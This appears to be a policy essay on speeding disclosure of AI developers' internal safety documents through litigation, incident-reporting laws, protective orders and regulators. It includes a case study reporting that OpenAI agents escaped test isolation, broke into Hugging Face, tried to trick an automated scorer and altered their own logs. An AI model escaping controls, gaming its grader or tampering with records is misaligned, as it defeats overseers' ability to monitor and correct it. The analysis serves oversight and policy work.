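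Other experts expect far more time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the AI experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), provided it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 2047. The panel was forecasting an AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That standard is about as demanding as outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks, so different definitions probably explain little of the gap between forecasts. On the experts' median, a rule made in April 2031 would be in force almost 19 years before AGI.

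The evidence for 2027 is hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence from their report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Later in November, OpenAI published fuller data about its own research and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Lifland and colleagues released their update in a hurry and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

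There is also reason to doubt the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. This does not prove that AGI is near, because people can misjudge the next 18 months and still be right about the decades after. But the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before METR's report, and some members may have changed their minds since.

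The table shows how much depends on the lags.

| Assumed lags after July 2026 | Documents public | Measure in force | Before 2028? | Before 2030? | Before 2050? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 months, then 24 for a new rule | April 2029 | April 2031 | No | No | Yes |
| 10 months, then 12 for a new rule | May 2027 | May 2028 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 months, then 3 under existing powers | May 2027 | August 2027 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

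Bartz took ten months from filing, so the last two rows assume that somebody sues immediately. SB 53 took roughly twelve months. If the critical year is 2027, faster courts would not be enough. Even if documents were released on the day of the harm, a response that took 24 months would not produce a rule until July 2028, so officials would have to use powers they already have. If the critical year is 2050, a slow lawsuit could still inform several rounds of legislation.

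None of these milestones is an exact deadline. Managers decide how to train and test a system months before it exists, so useful rules may have to come earlier. Rules could also help after a milestone if people still control the AI systems. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If companies or governments paused because of an early disclosure, documents from slower lawsuits would have more time to be useful.

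### Disclosure without a lawsuit after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13, 2026, after OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during a test of their hacking skills. The public learned a great deal about the attack within seven weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What outsiders learned | Days after 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems | 5 |
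| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible | 10 |
| 28–29 July | OpenAI gave more details, and Hugging Face published a technical account | 17–18 |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff described how the agents had communicated with each other | 25 |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research a 91-page one | 46 |

The early statements were less accurate than the later ones. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the models had been trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) still gave that explanation eight days later. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. A regulator who acted on the first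 explanation might have told developers to keep answers away from their models. The later explanation suggests protecting the scoring system and the records of what agents do, since the agents had also tampered with their own logs.

OpenAI's July statement also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the August report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the company found evidence the next day that its agents were to blame. The two accounts are compatible, but readers of the July statement would not have known that OpenAI had been unaware of the attack for about a week.

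The largest gap in the August reports is the weeks before the attack. OpenAI said the behaviour behind it had emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the earlier period. In that account, the company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

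Lawyers questioning OpenAI's staff under oath could ask who saw those signals, whether anybody proposed stopping the tests and who decided to continue. They could also demand the messages staff sent in May and June, and the exact instructions the researchers gave the agents, which OpenAI left out of its report. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards. A witness could explain who approved that and what they thought might go wrong. OpenAI has deactivated the research prototype that led the attack, but the people who ignored or missed the warnings may be running later tests.

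Discovery would not necessarily have produced better technical evidence than voluntary cooperation did. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff. Few plaintiffs' lawyers could have analysed that much material in weeks. Cooperation revealed what the agents did much faster than discovery would have, although testimony would be better evidence of what managers knew.

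The reports may also make discovery more efficient. Eight states cited OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face in their lawsuits seven weeks after the reports came out, as Bernard and Hendrix described. Lawyers who already know the dates and the type of test can make narrow requests, which judges are more likely to grant. But a company whose report is quoted against it so soon may write a less candid one next time.

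### What developers must report within days

OpenAI chose what to publish about Hugging Face and when, but several laws now require developers to report some incidents.

| Rules | Deadline | What the report must contain | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with the governor, legislators and other agencies |
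| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The harm, the chain of events, the model, the developer's response and an analysis of the causes | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

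California's 24-hour warning goes to whichever police or public safety agency can deal with the danger. The EU's AI Act itself only requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The number of days comes from a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed but Meta has not. Signatories must also send updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

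These deadlines are short enough for officials to restrict a model or set conditions for the next release. But they start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. OpenAI found out on 20 July and publicly acknowledged the attack the next day. A five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July and a 15-day one on 4 August. Mandatory reporting matters more when a company would prefer to stay silent, but it cannot make a company notice an attack sooner.

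The definitions also exclude many incidents. SB 53 covers a model that escapes control and injures or kills someone, and certain thefts of a model that lead to injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No one was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, but the agents altered their logs, so it might still qualify under a fourth category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The law requires that such deception materially increase the risk of catastrophe, and a developer could argue that it did not. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify in California, although the EU's rules include incidents that lead indirectly to a death.

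The public may learn little from any of these reports. California's reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. EU officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The regulator may therefore wait two weeks for disclosure while everyone else still waits years. That is enough for decisions the regulator can make alone, but legislators who want to know why a company ignored warnings would learn little from a short description. The analysis of causes that the EU requires would help them most, though the developer writes it and nobody testifies under oath.

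SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are the only documents discussed here whose disclosure does not depend on a harm. They could matter a great deal, because Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may keep their most advanced systems internal for long periods and use them to help build their successors, where outside regulators cannot see them. The prototype that led the Hugging Face attack was an internal model that OpenAI never planned to release.

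### When the first disaster is too large to learn from

The timing test assumes that people can still act after the harm. A large enough disaster could leave nobody able to sue, or do damage that no later rule could undo. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in November that there was a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones called such short timelines an outlier, since most people in AI safety expect risks that extreme to be a few years away. On either view, the evidence for preventing a first catastrophe has to come from smaller, earlier incidents.

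The nuclear industry had such evidence before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling. There was no serious damage, because they found the problem after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, warned in an internal memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. The company did not pass his advice on to the plants. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, in another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at 97% of full power, and about half its core melted.

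Dunn's memo was useful because the same sequence of mistakes could happen again at a plant with the same design. The first event stayed small because the plant was running at low power, which no one had chosen as a safeguard. A near miss is most informative about a larger disaster if the same protections failed and only luck limited the damage, and much less informative if the larger disaster would happen in a completely different way.

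After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to estimate how close each incident had come to damaging a reactor's core. The reasoning is simple:

expected disasters per year = near misses per year × chance that the remaining safeguards fail

Six near misses a year, each with a 2% chance of becoming a disaster, would mean about one disaster every eight years. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of disaster because they know which pumps and valves were still working. Nobody can do this reliably for AI agents. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intruders while OpenAI was still unaware of them, but a hospital with weaker defences might not have stopped them. Internal documents could improve both estimates by showing how many similar incidents OpenAI had already seen and which of its safeguards had worked. A simple count could mislead, though, because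 a company that looks harder for near misses will find more.

The attack is fairly good evidence about one larger danger, capable agents escaping control, because a worse escape would also have to get past a developer's isolation and monitoring, and staff would again have to decide what to do about early warnings. The attack is weaker evidence about what agents would do if they had a goal other than a good test score, and it is of little use for judging whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

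Documents from the ChatGPT injury cases have similar limits. They are relevant to catastrophic risk mainly where the same people, procedures and pressures would shape decisions about more dangerous models. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager fails in a very different way from an agent that attacks a power grid, so GPT-4o's test scores are almost no help in judging the second danger. But if GPT-4o's developers cut short its safety tests to beat a rival, the same managers might do so with a model that can attack power grids.

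People also tend to draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants judged a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck almost as favourably as one whose mission had gone well. Emails written after a near miss can show whether a company mistook a lucky escape for proof that its safeguards worked.

Lawsuits are badly suited to obtaining those emails, because a near miss often leaves no one with a reason to sue. Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, and the public learned of Dunn's memo only after the accident he had tried to prevent. Hugging Face did suffer a break-in, but it chose to investigate with OpenAI, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its help. Iowa's claim over the testing of agents is unusually valuable because a state attorney general does not need an injured client. If that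 case moved as fast as Bartz, OpenAI's internal records of the attack could become public in August 2027.

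## What would shorten the delay

Judges, legislators and regulators could all bring internal safety documents out earlier, but they control different parts of the delay. A judge can hurry a developer only after somebody sues. Legislators can require a company to report a death before any lawsuit begins, and in most states the attorney general can demand a company's files without a lawsuit.

### Producing the main documents first

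A judge could order an AI developer to hand over a fixed set of safety documents before the lawyers negotiate over individual requests. In a case about a death linked to a chatbot, the set might contain the model's testing plan and results, reports of similar incidents, the record of who approved the release and any written objections from staff. Judges can already order this case by case. Federal Rule 16.1, in force since December 2025, encourages judges in multidistrict litigation to discuss early with the lawyers how they will exchange basic information.

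Federal courts have tested early exchange of information in employment discrimination cases. In a pilot that began in 2011, about 75 judges adopted a standard list of documents and facts that both sides had to exchange within 30 days of the employer's first response to the complaint. *Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Adverse Action* (Cantone and Lee, 2018), a study for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, compared 869 pilot cases with 873 similar ones. The pilot cases took longer to close, with a median of 11.5 months against 10.2. Connecticut supplied nearly two thirds of the pilot cases, and without them the medians were 10.6 and 10.2 months, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lawyers filed discovery motions in 22% of the pilot cases and 31% of the others. Part of that gap arose because Connecticut's courts typically issued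 a standard protective order without waiting for a motion.

The results give little reason to expect that early production will end lawsuits sooner. They are weaker evidence about disclosure, because Cantone and Lee measured when cases closed, not when the plaintiffs received documents. The typical employment case also closes within a year, so it has little delay to remove compared with a suit against an AI developer.

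OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025. Under the pilot's deadline, the Raines' lawyers would have had the main safety documents by the end of December, less than nine months after Adam's death and while GPT-4o was still in ChatGPT. A year after OpenAI's answer, the press had still not reported any order on what the company must produce. The deadline could therefore save nearly a year, although OpenAI may have handed over some documents without publicity. A motion to dismiss also started the pilot's 30-day clock, so a defendant could not postpone production by filing one. The drawback is that a company sometimes has to search its files for a lawsuit that the judge then dismisses.

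An early trial date helps the public more directly, because the lawyers show documents to the jury in open court. Musk's fast-tracked case against OpenAI reached trial about a year sooner than the median federal case that goes to trial. In California, section 36 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge give a case priority in the interests of justice, and the trial must then begin within 120 days. But a state appeals court held in 2022 that the judge in a coordinated proceeding may refuse priority even to elderly, seriously ill plaintiffs who would otherwise have a right to it. Schulman could still choose one ChatGPT case for an early bellwether trial.

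120 days is very little time for experts to test a model, and other plaintiffs would wait longer. The social media companies also settled most of their cases shortly before trial. A judge who wants the documents to come out would do better to order early production before setting a trial date.

### Who may read them

Brooke Melton's parents learned about GM's faulty ignition switch before the federal car-safety regulator did. *Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) recounts that they could not warn anyone because of a December 2011 protective order that both sides had agreed to. The regulator's former chief counsel said it could have acted sooner with the Meltons' evidence. The Meltons' lawyer questioned a GM engineer about the altered part in April 2013, about nine months before the recall, so permission to call the regulator might have saved most of that time.

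Judges rarely question protective orders that both sides request. Engstrom and her colleagues, most of them at Stanford Law School, analysed more than 2.2 million federal dockets from 2005 to 2014 and estimated that judges granted 95% to 97% of these joint requests. More than half of the judges who considered at least 25 joint requests never refused one.

The easiest reform is to add a sentence to the protective order that lets either side give safety evidence to a regulator. The car-safety agency recommended this to lawyers and judges in 2016. Lawyers can propose the sentence, and a judge can insist on it. A regulator can keep what it receives confidential, so the company loses little that deserves protection. Congress could make this a general rule. According to Reuters, earlier versions of a federal Sunshine in Litigation Act would have let litigants share health and safety evidence with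 regulators regardless of any protective order. A 1994 bill to limit secrecy in such cases failed in the Senate by two votes, and none of its successors had passed when Reuters investigated in 2019. A version for AI would also have to specify which agency counts as the regulator.

A company that wants to keep a document secret after a lawyer files it in court has to ask the judge to seal it. Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues (2026), in *[Sealed Document]*, found that federal judges grant at least 90% of these requests. In three quarters of them, the other side neither objected nor openly joined the request. Judge Richard Seeborg, who has the Soelberg estate's case, denied the sealing requests before him in a 2025 drug-pricing ruling. He admitted in that ruling that judges often grant such requests because leaving a document sealed is easier than explaining why it should be open, as The Volokh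 Conspiracy (2025) reported.

The law on sealing court documents is much stricter than the practice. Most appeals courts require a judge to give specific reasons for sealing a document, but in a sample of more than 600 orders, only about 3% contained a particular factual finding. More than half sealed entire filings (Engstrom 2026, *Suggestion for a New Federal Rule of Civil Procedure*). The cases date from 2005 to 2011, so judges may have become more careful since.

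Her letter asks the committee that drafts the federal rules to require a compelling reason for every seal, even if nobody objects, and to let any member of the public oppose one. The committee had dropped the subject in 2025, partly because it thought a clarification unnecessary. The proposal would open a document seven days after a judge refused to seal it, but it sets no deadline for the judge's decision, and the document stays secret while the judge decides. A 30-day deadline for that decision would limit this delay, and it looks feasible because the public could read most of the states' complaint against Meta about a month after they filed it.

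Someone still has to object to a seal. Reuters' *The quiet consensus fueling US court secrecy* (2026) describes a proposal to pay the legal fees of outsiders who successfully challenge one, and the Stanford group is hiring a lawyer to bring such challenges. Dow Jones's request in the Tumbler Ridge case suggests that outside challenges can work, but a newspaper publisher is unlikely to pay lawyers to unseal the files of an obscure case.

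Even a perfect sealing rule would not cover documents that no lawyer has filed. Federal rules once required the parties to file much of their discovery with the court. In 1978, according to Reuters, Ronald Motley, a lawyer for sick asbestos workers, found a public list of evidence in a Newark courthouse. It led him to the papers of an asbestos company's former president, who had written in 1935 that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better. No protective order stopped Motley from sharing the papers, and a congressman used them in hearings within months. Though more than 40 years old, they undercut the industry's attempt to make taxpayers pay some of the workers' claims. Since 2000 the federal rules have barred parties from filing discovery material until they use it in the case, mainly because clerks could not store it all. Electronic filing has eased the storage problem, but nobody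 could review millions of pages for private details before posting them.

### Laws against hiding a hazard

Some states forbid judges to conceal dangers to the public. Florida's *Sunshine in Litigation Act* (1990) bars any court order that has the purpose or effect of concealing a "public hazard" or information about one. It also makes agreements to conceal a hazard unenforceable, so it covers private settlements that no judge sees. That coverage matters for the worst injuries, because a federal study found that sealed settlements were rare but occurred most often in cases involving death or serious disability, according to ABA Journal's *Not keeping a secret* (2004).

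Florida's courts have enforced the law, though apparently not often. In 2005 an appeals court upheld it against Goodyear, which wanted to keep documents from a lawsuit over a defective tyre secret (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Florida Sunshine in Litigation Law Is Upheld*, 2005). Other rulings have narrowed it. Judge Gross held that a lending practice that costs people only money is not a public hazard. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, an appeals court said in a case about the Ford Explorer that a plaintiff cannot use the law simply to have a product declared dangerous. The court said the law applies when someone tries to keep specific information from the public. Shaw, in *Sunshine in litigation*, was surprised by how seldom courts had interpreted the law. There is no figure for how much sooner documents come out in Florida because of it.

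Florida's own suit against OpenAI could test whether the law still applies once a model has been withdrawn. The law defines a hazard as something that "has caused and is likely to cause injury", so OpenAI could argue that a withdrawn model no longer qualifies. But the definition covers procedures as well as products, so Florida could reply that a careless way of approving releases is still likely to injure people, whichever model comes next. No court appears to have ruled on such an argument.

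Texas went further in 1990. Its Rule 76a presumes that court records are open and counts unfiled discovery as a court record if it concerns a probable harm to public health or safety (Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, 1997). Two justices of the state's supreme court, Gonzalez and Hecht (1990), objected that nobody could estimate how much work the rule would create for judges. In 2021 the supreme court told its advisory committee that judges and lawyers had complained about the procedure ever since (Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee, 2021), and the committee then considered whether to exclude unfiled discovery and settlements (Texas Supreme Court Advisory Committee, 2022). The complaints suggest that a law limiting secrecy needs a simple procedure as much as a strong principle. A legislature could, for example, open only the fixed set of safety documents and leave the rules for other discovery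 unchanged.

### Reporting claims to a regulator

These reforms all depend on a lawsuit producing documents. Two older American laws instead require manufacturers to tell a regulator about lawsuits and claims.

Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from one model of a product end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a fixed two-year period. The manufacturer has 30 days to report them. The current period began on 1 January 2025 and ends on 31 December 2026, when the count returns to zero. The section's main strength is that a company cannot avoid the duty by settling in secret.

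The section would have done little in the ChatGPT cases, even if a chatbot counted as a consumer product, which is doubtful. It applies only after three cases have ended, though a settlement counts as well as a judgment. By early December 2026 OpenAI had lost none of the 33 coordinated cases and was not known to have settled any. The three cases must also involve the same model. If one faulty filter led to two deaths each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, no model would reach three.

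Carmakers have to report much sooner. After Firestone tyre failures on Ford Explorers killed many people, Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000. It requires large carmakers to tell the safety regulator every three months about each death or injury that somebody blames on a possible defect. A letter demanding money is enough, even if nobody has proved the claim or filed a case. Carmakers must also report how many complaints, warranty claims and reports from their own staff and dealers they receive. The regulator publishes the death and injury reports but keeps much of the rest confidential.

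The table applies the carmakers' deadline, 60 days after the end of the quarter, to three ChatGPT cases, on the assumption that OpenAI first learned of each death through the lawsuit.

| Case | Death | Suit filed | Report due | Months after death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | 11 April 2025 | August 2025 | 29 November 2025 | 8 |
| Nelson | 31 May 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 29 August 2026 | 15 |
| Wan | 12 February 2026 | 27 October 2026 | 1 March 2027 | 13 |

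Only the report on Adam Raine would have reached a regulator before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. But that report would have come before the deaths of Bowen Wan and Mathias Habib, and it could have given the regulator grounds to demand OpenAI's internal records. A letter or message from a relative would start the reporting period earlier than a lawsuit would.

An AI version would have to count written claims and credible notices of death, serious injury or psychiatric emergency, including notices from doctors and police. Each report would need to identify the exact model version, the active safeguards and the kind of failure. The regulator could then add up failures of a shared filter across model generations. Companies that build products on a developer's API would have to pass on the claims they receive. The regulator would also need to know how many people use the product, because some of ChatGPT's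 many users will die for unrelated reasons.

The carmakers' experience also shows how a reporting law can fail. Honda failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury between 2003 and 2014 and paid $70 million in penalties. The regulator received complaints and crash reports about GM cars for years and twice decided not to investigate. A reporting law therefore needs penalties for companies that omit claims, and the regulator needs enough staff to read the claims it receives. Congress could pass such a law for AI, or a state could, such as California, which already has an office that receives AI incident reports.

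### Demands from attorneys general, and shared evidence

Most state attorneys general can issue a civil investigative demand to get documents before suing. Texas's attorney general sent such demands to Meta and Character Technologies in August 2025 over chatbots that he said posed as mental health tools. A state that uses one avoids the motion to dismiss and the argument over which court should hear the case. If a state acted soon after a death, it could have a company's test results within a few months, before most families had sued.

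In practice, investigations take much longer, as the two-year inquiry into Meta did. A company can delay one by asking a judge to narrow or cancel a demand, and British Columbia's privacy commissioner faces this kind of delay with OpenAI. Legislatures could help by setting short deadlines for these disputes and paying for technical staff. The public usually has to wait until the state files a complaint.

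The power can also be abused, since most attorneys general are elected politicians. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Texas demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI developer that criticised a state's leaders could face similar treatment.

Sharing evidence between lawsuits costs little and can save months. The copyright plaintiffs already have testimony from Musk's case, and the federal appeals court for the western states said in 2003 that it strongly favours such sharing because it avoids repeated discovery. The judges in the nine states' suits against OpenAI could agree that whatever the company produces in one case goes to the lawyers in all of them, under the same confidentiality terms, so that it searches its files only once. The Heritage Foundation's *'Sunshine' Should Not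 Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation* warned that wider access to discovery would let lawyers fish for evidence and file follow-on suits in large numbers. That is a real drawback if the new suits are weak, but sharing among existing cases does not create new suits.

### Wilf-Townsend's alternatives

Wilf-Townsend would rely less on courts. He lists alternatives or complements: rules and enforcement by agencies, clear lines for liability or safe harbours, competent third-party auditors and faster court procedure. He mainly wants companies to learn sooner what the law requires. Some of his remedies would also bring documents to light, but others could keep them hidden.

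An agency rule can require a developer to submit safety documents on a schedule, even if nobody has been hurt. California already requires this for summaries of risks from internal models. Writing the rule takes a year or two, but after that the agency gets the documents without a lawsuit. However, the agency has to decide in advance what to ask for, while a plaintiff's lawyer who finds an unexpected email can question the person who sent it.

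A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. The company learns whether it is protected, and judges can dismiss many suits early, before discovery has produced any evidence. A badly designed safe harbour could therefore leave the public knowing less than it does now. Legislators could avoid this by protecting only developers that give a regulator their testing plans, results and release decisions before launch. The regulator would have the documents before any harm occurred, although it would still have to check that the developers had been honest.

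Auditors can work faster than a lawsuit, but without legal powers they cannot compel anyone to answer. A company can also limit what they examine, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, or what they publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report. A law could let auditors set their own questions and send the full report to a regulator.

Wilf-Townsend also wants judges to reconsider how much extra evidence is worth waiting for. A judge who rules early may misunderstand the technology and set a bad rule for every later model. Requiring documents early doesn't create that risk, because a judge can order a developer to produce its safety files in the second month and still take two years to decide who is liable.

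### What should stay secret

Companies have good reasons to keep some material confidential. A rival could use details of how a developer trains its models, and a criminal could use a test report that explains how to get past a filter. These concerns apply much less to a message in which a manager cuts a week from the testing schedule. Companies also tend to ask for far more secrecy than they need. Engstrom and colleagues describe a case in which a trial court let the parties seal 8,000 pages, but on appeal the parties tried to protect only one of those pages.

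Tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks need stricter handling. A regulator or a court-appointed expert could read the full results while the public gets a version that omits the method. Judge Corley's order on the Tumbler Ridge logs took a similar approach.

User privacy is a stronger objection to disclosing chat logs than to disclosing company records. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and removing their names may not hide who they are. Most of what a regulator needs to know about a decision to release a model is in test reports and staff messages, which contain little private information about users. A fixed set of safety documents could leave out all chats except those of the person whose injury is at issue, if the family agrees.

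Earlier disclosure might also push companies into settling weak claims, because an embarrassing email can be expensive even if it proves nothing. In 1994 a Ford lawyer told Congress that publicity about unproven allegations misleads the public and harms the company, according to Reuters. *Pilot Project for Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Diverse Action* reported that early cases in the employment pilot seemed more likely to settle, but in Cantone and Lee's larger sample the settlement rates were almost the same, 48% and 45%. Those cases involved little publicity, so an AI developer preparing to sell shares might behave differently.

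A law against settlements that keep a company's documents secret could also hurt families, because a company may pay more for secrecy and families may need the money. Early production of the safety documents partly avoids this conflict if the judge's order also sends them to a regulator. The regulator then has the documents before the family and the company discuss a settlement, so they can't bargain over whether it sees them.
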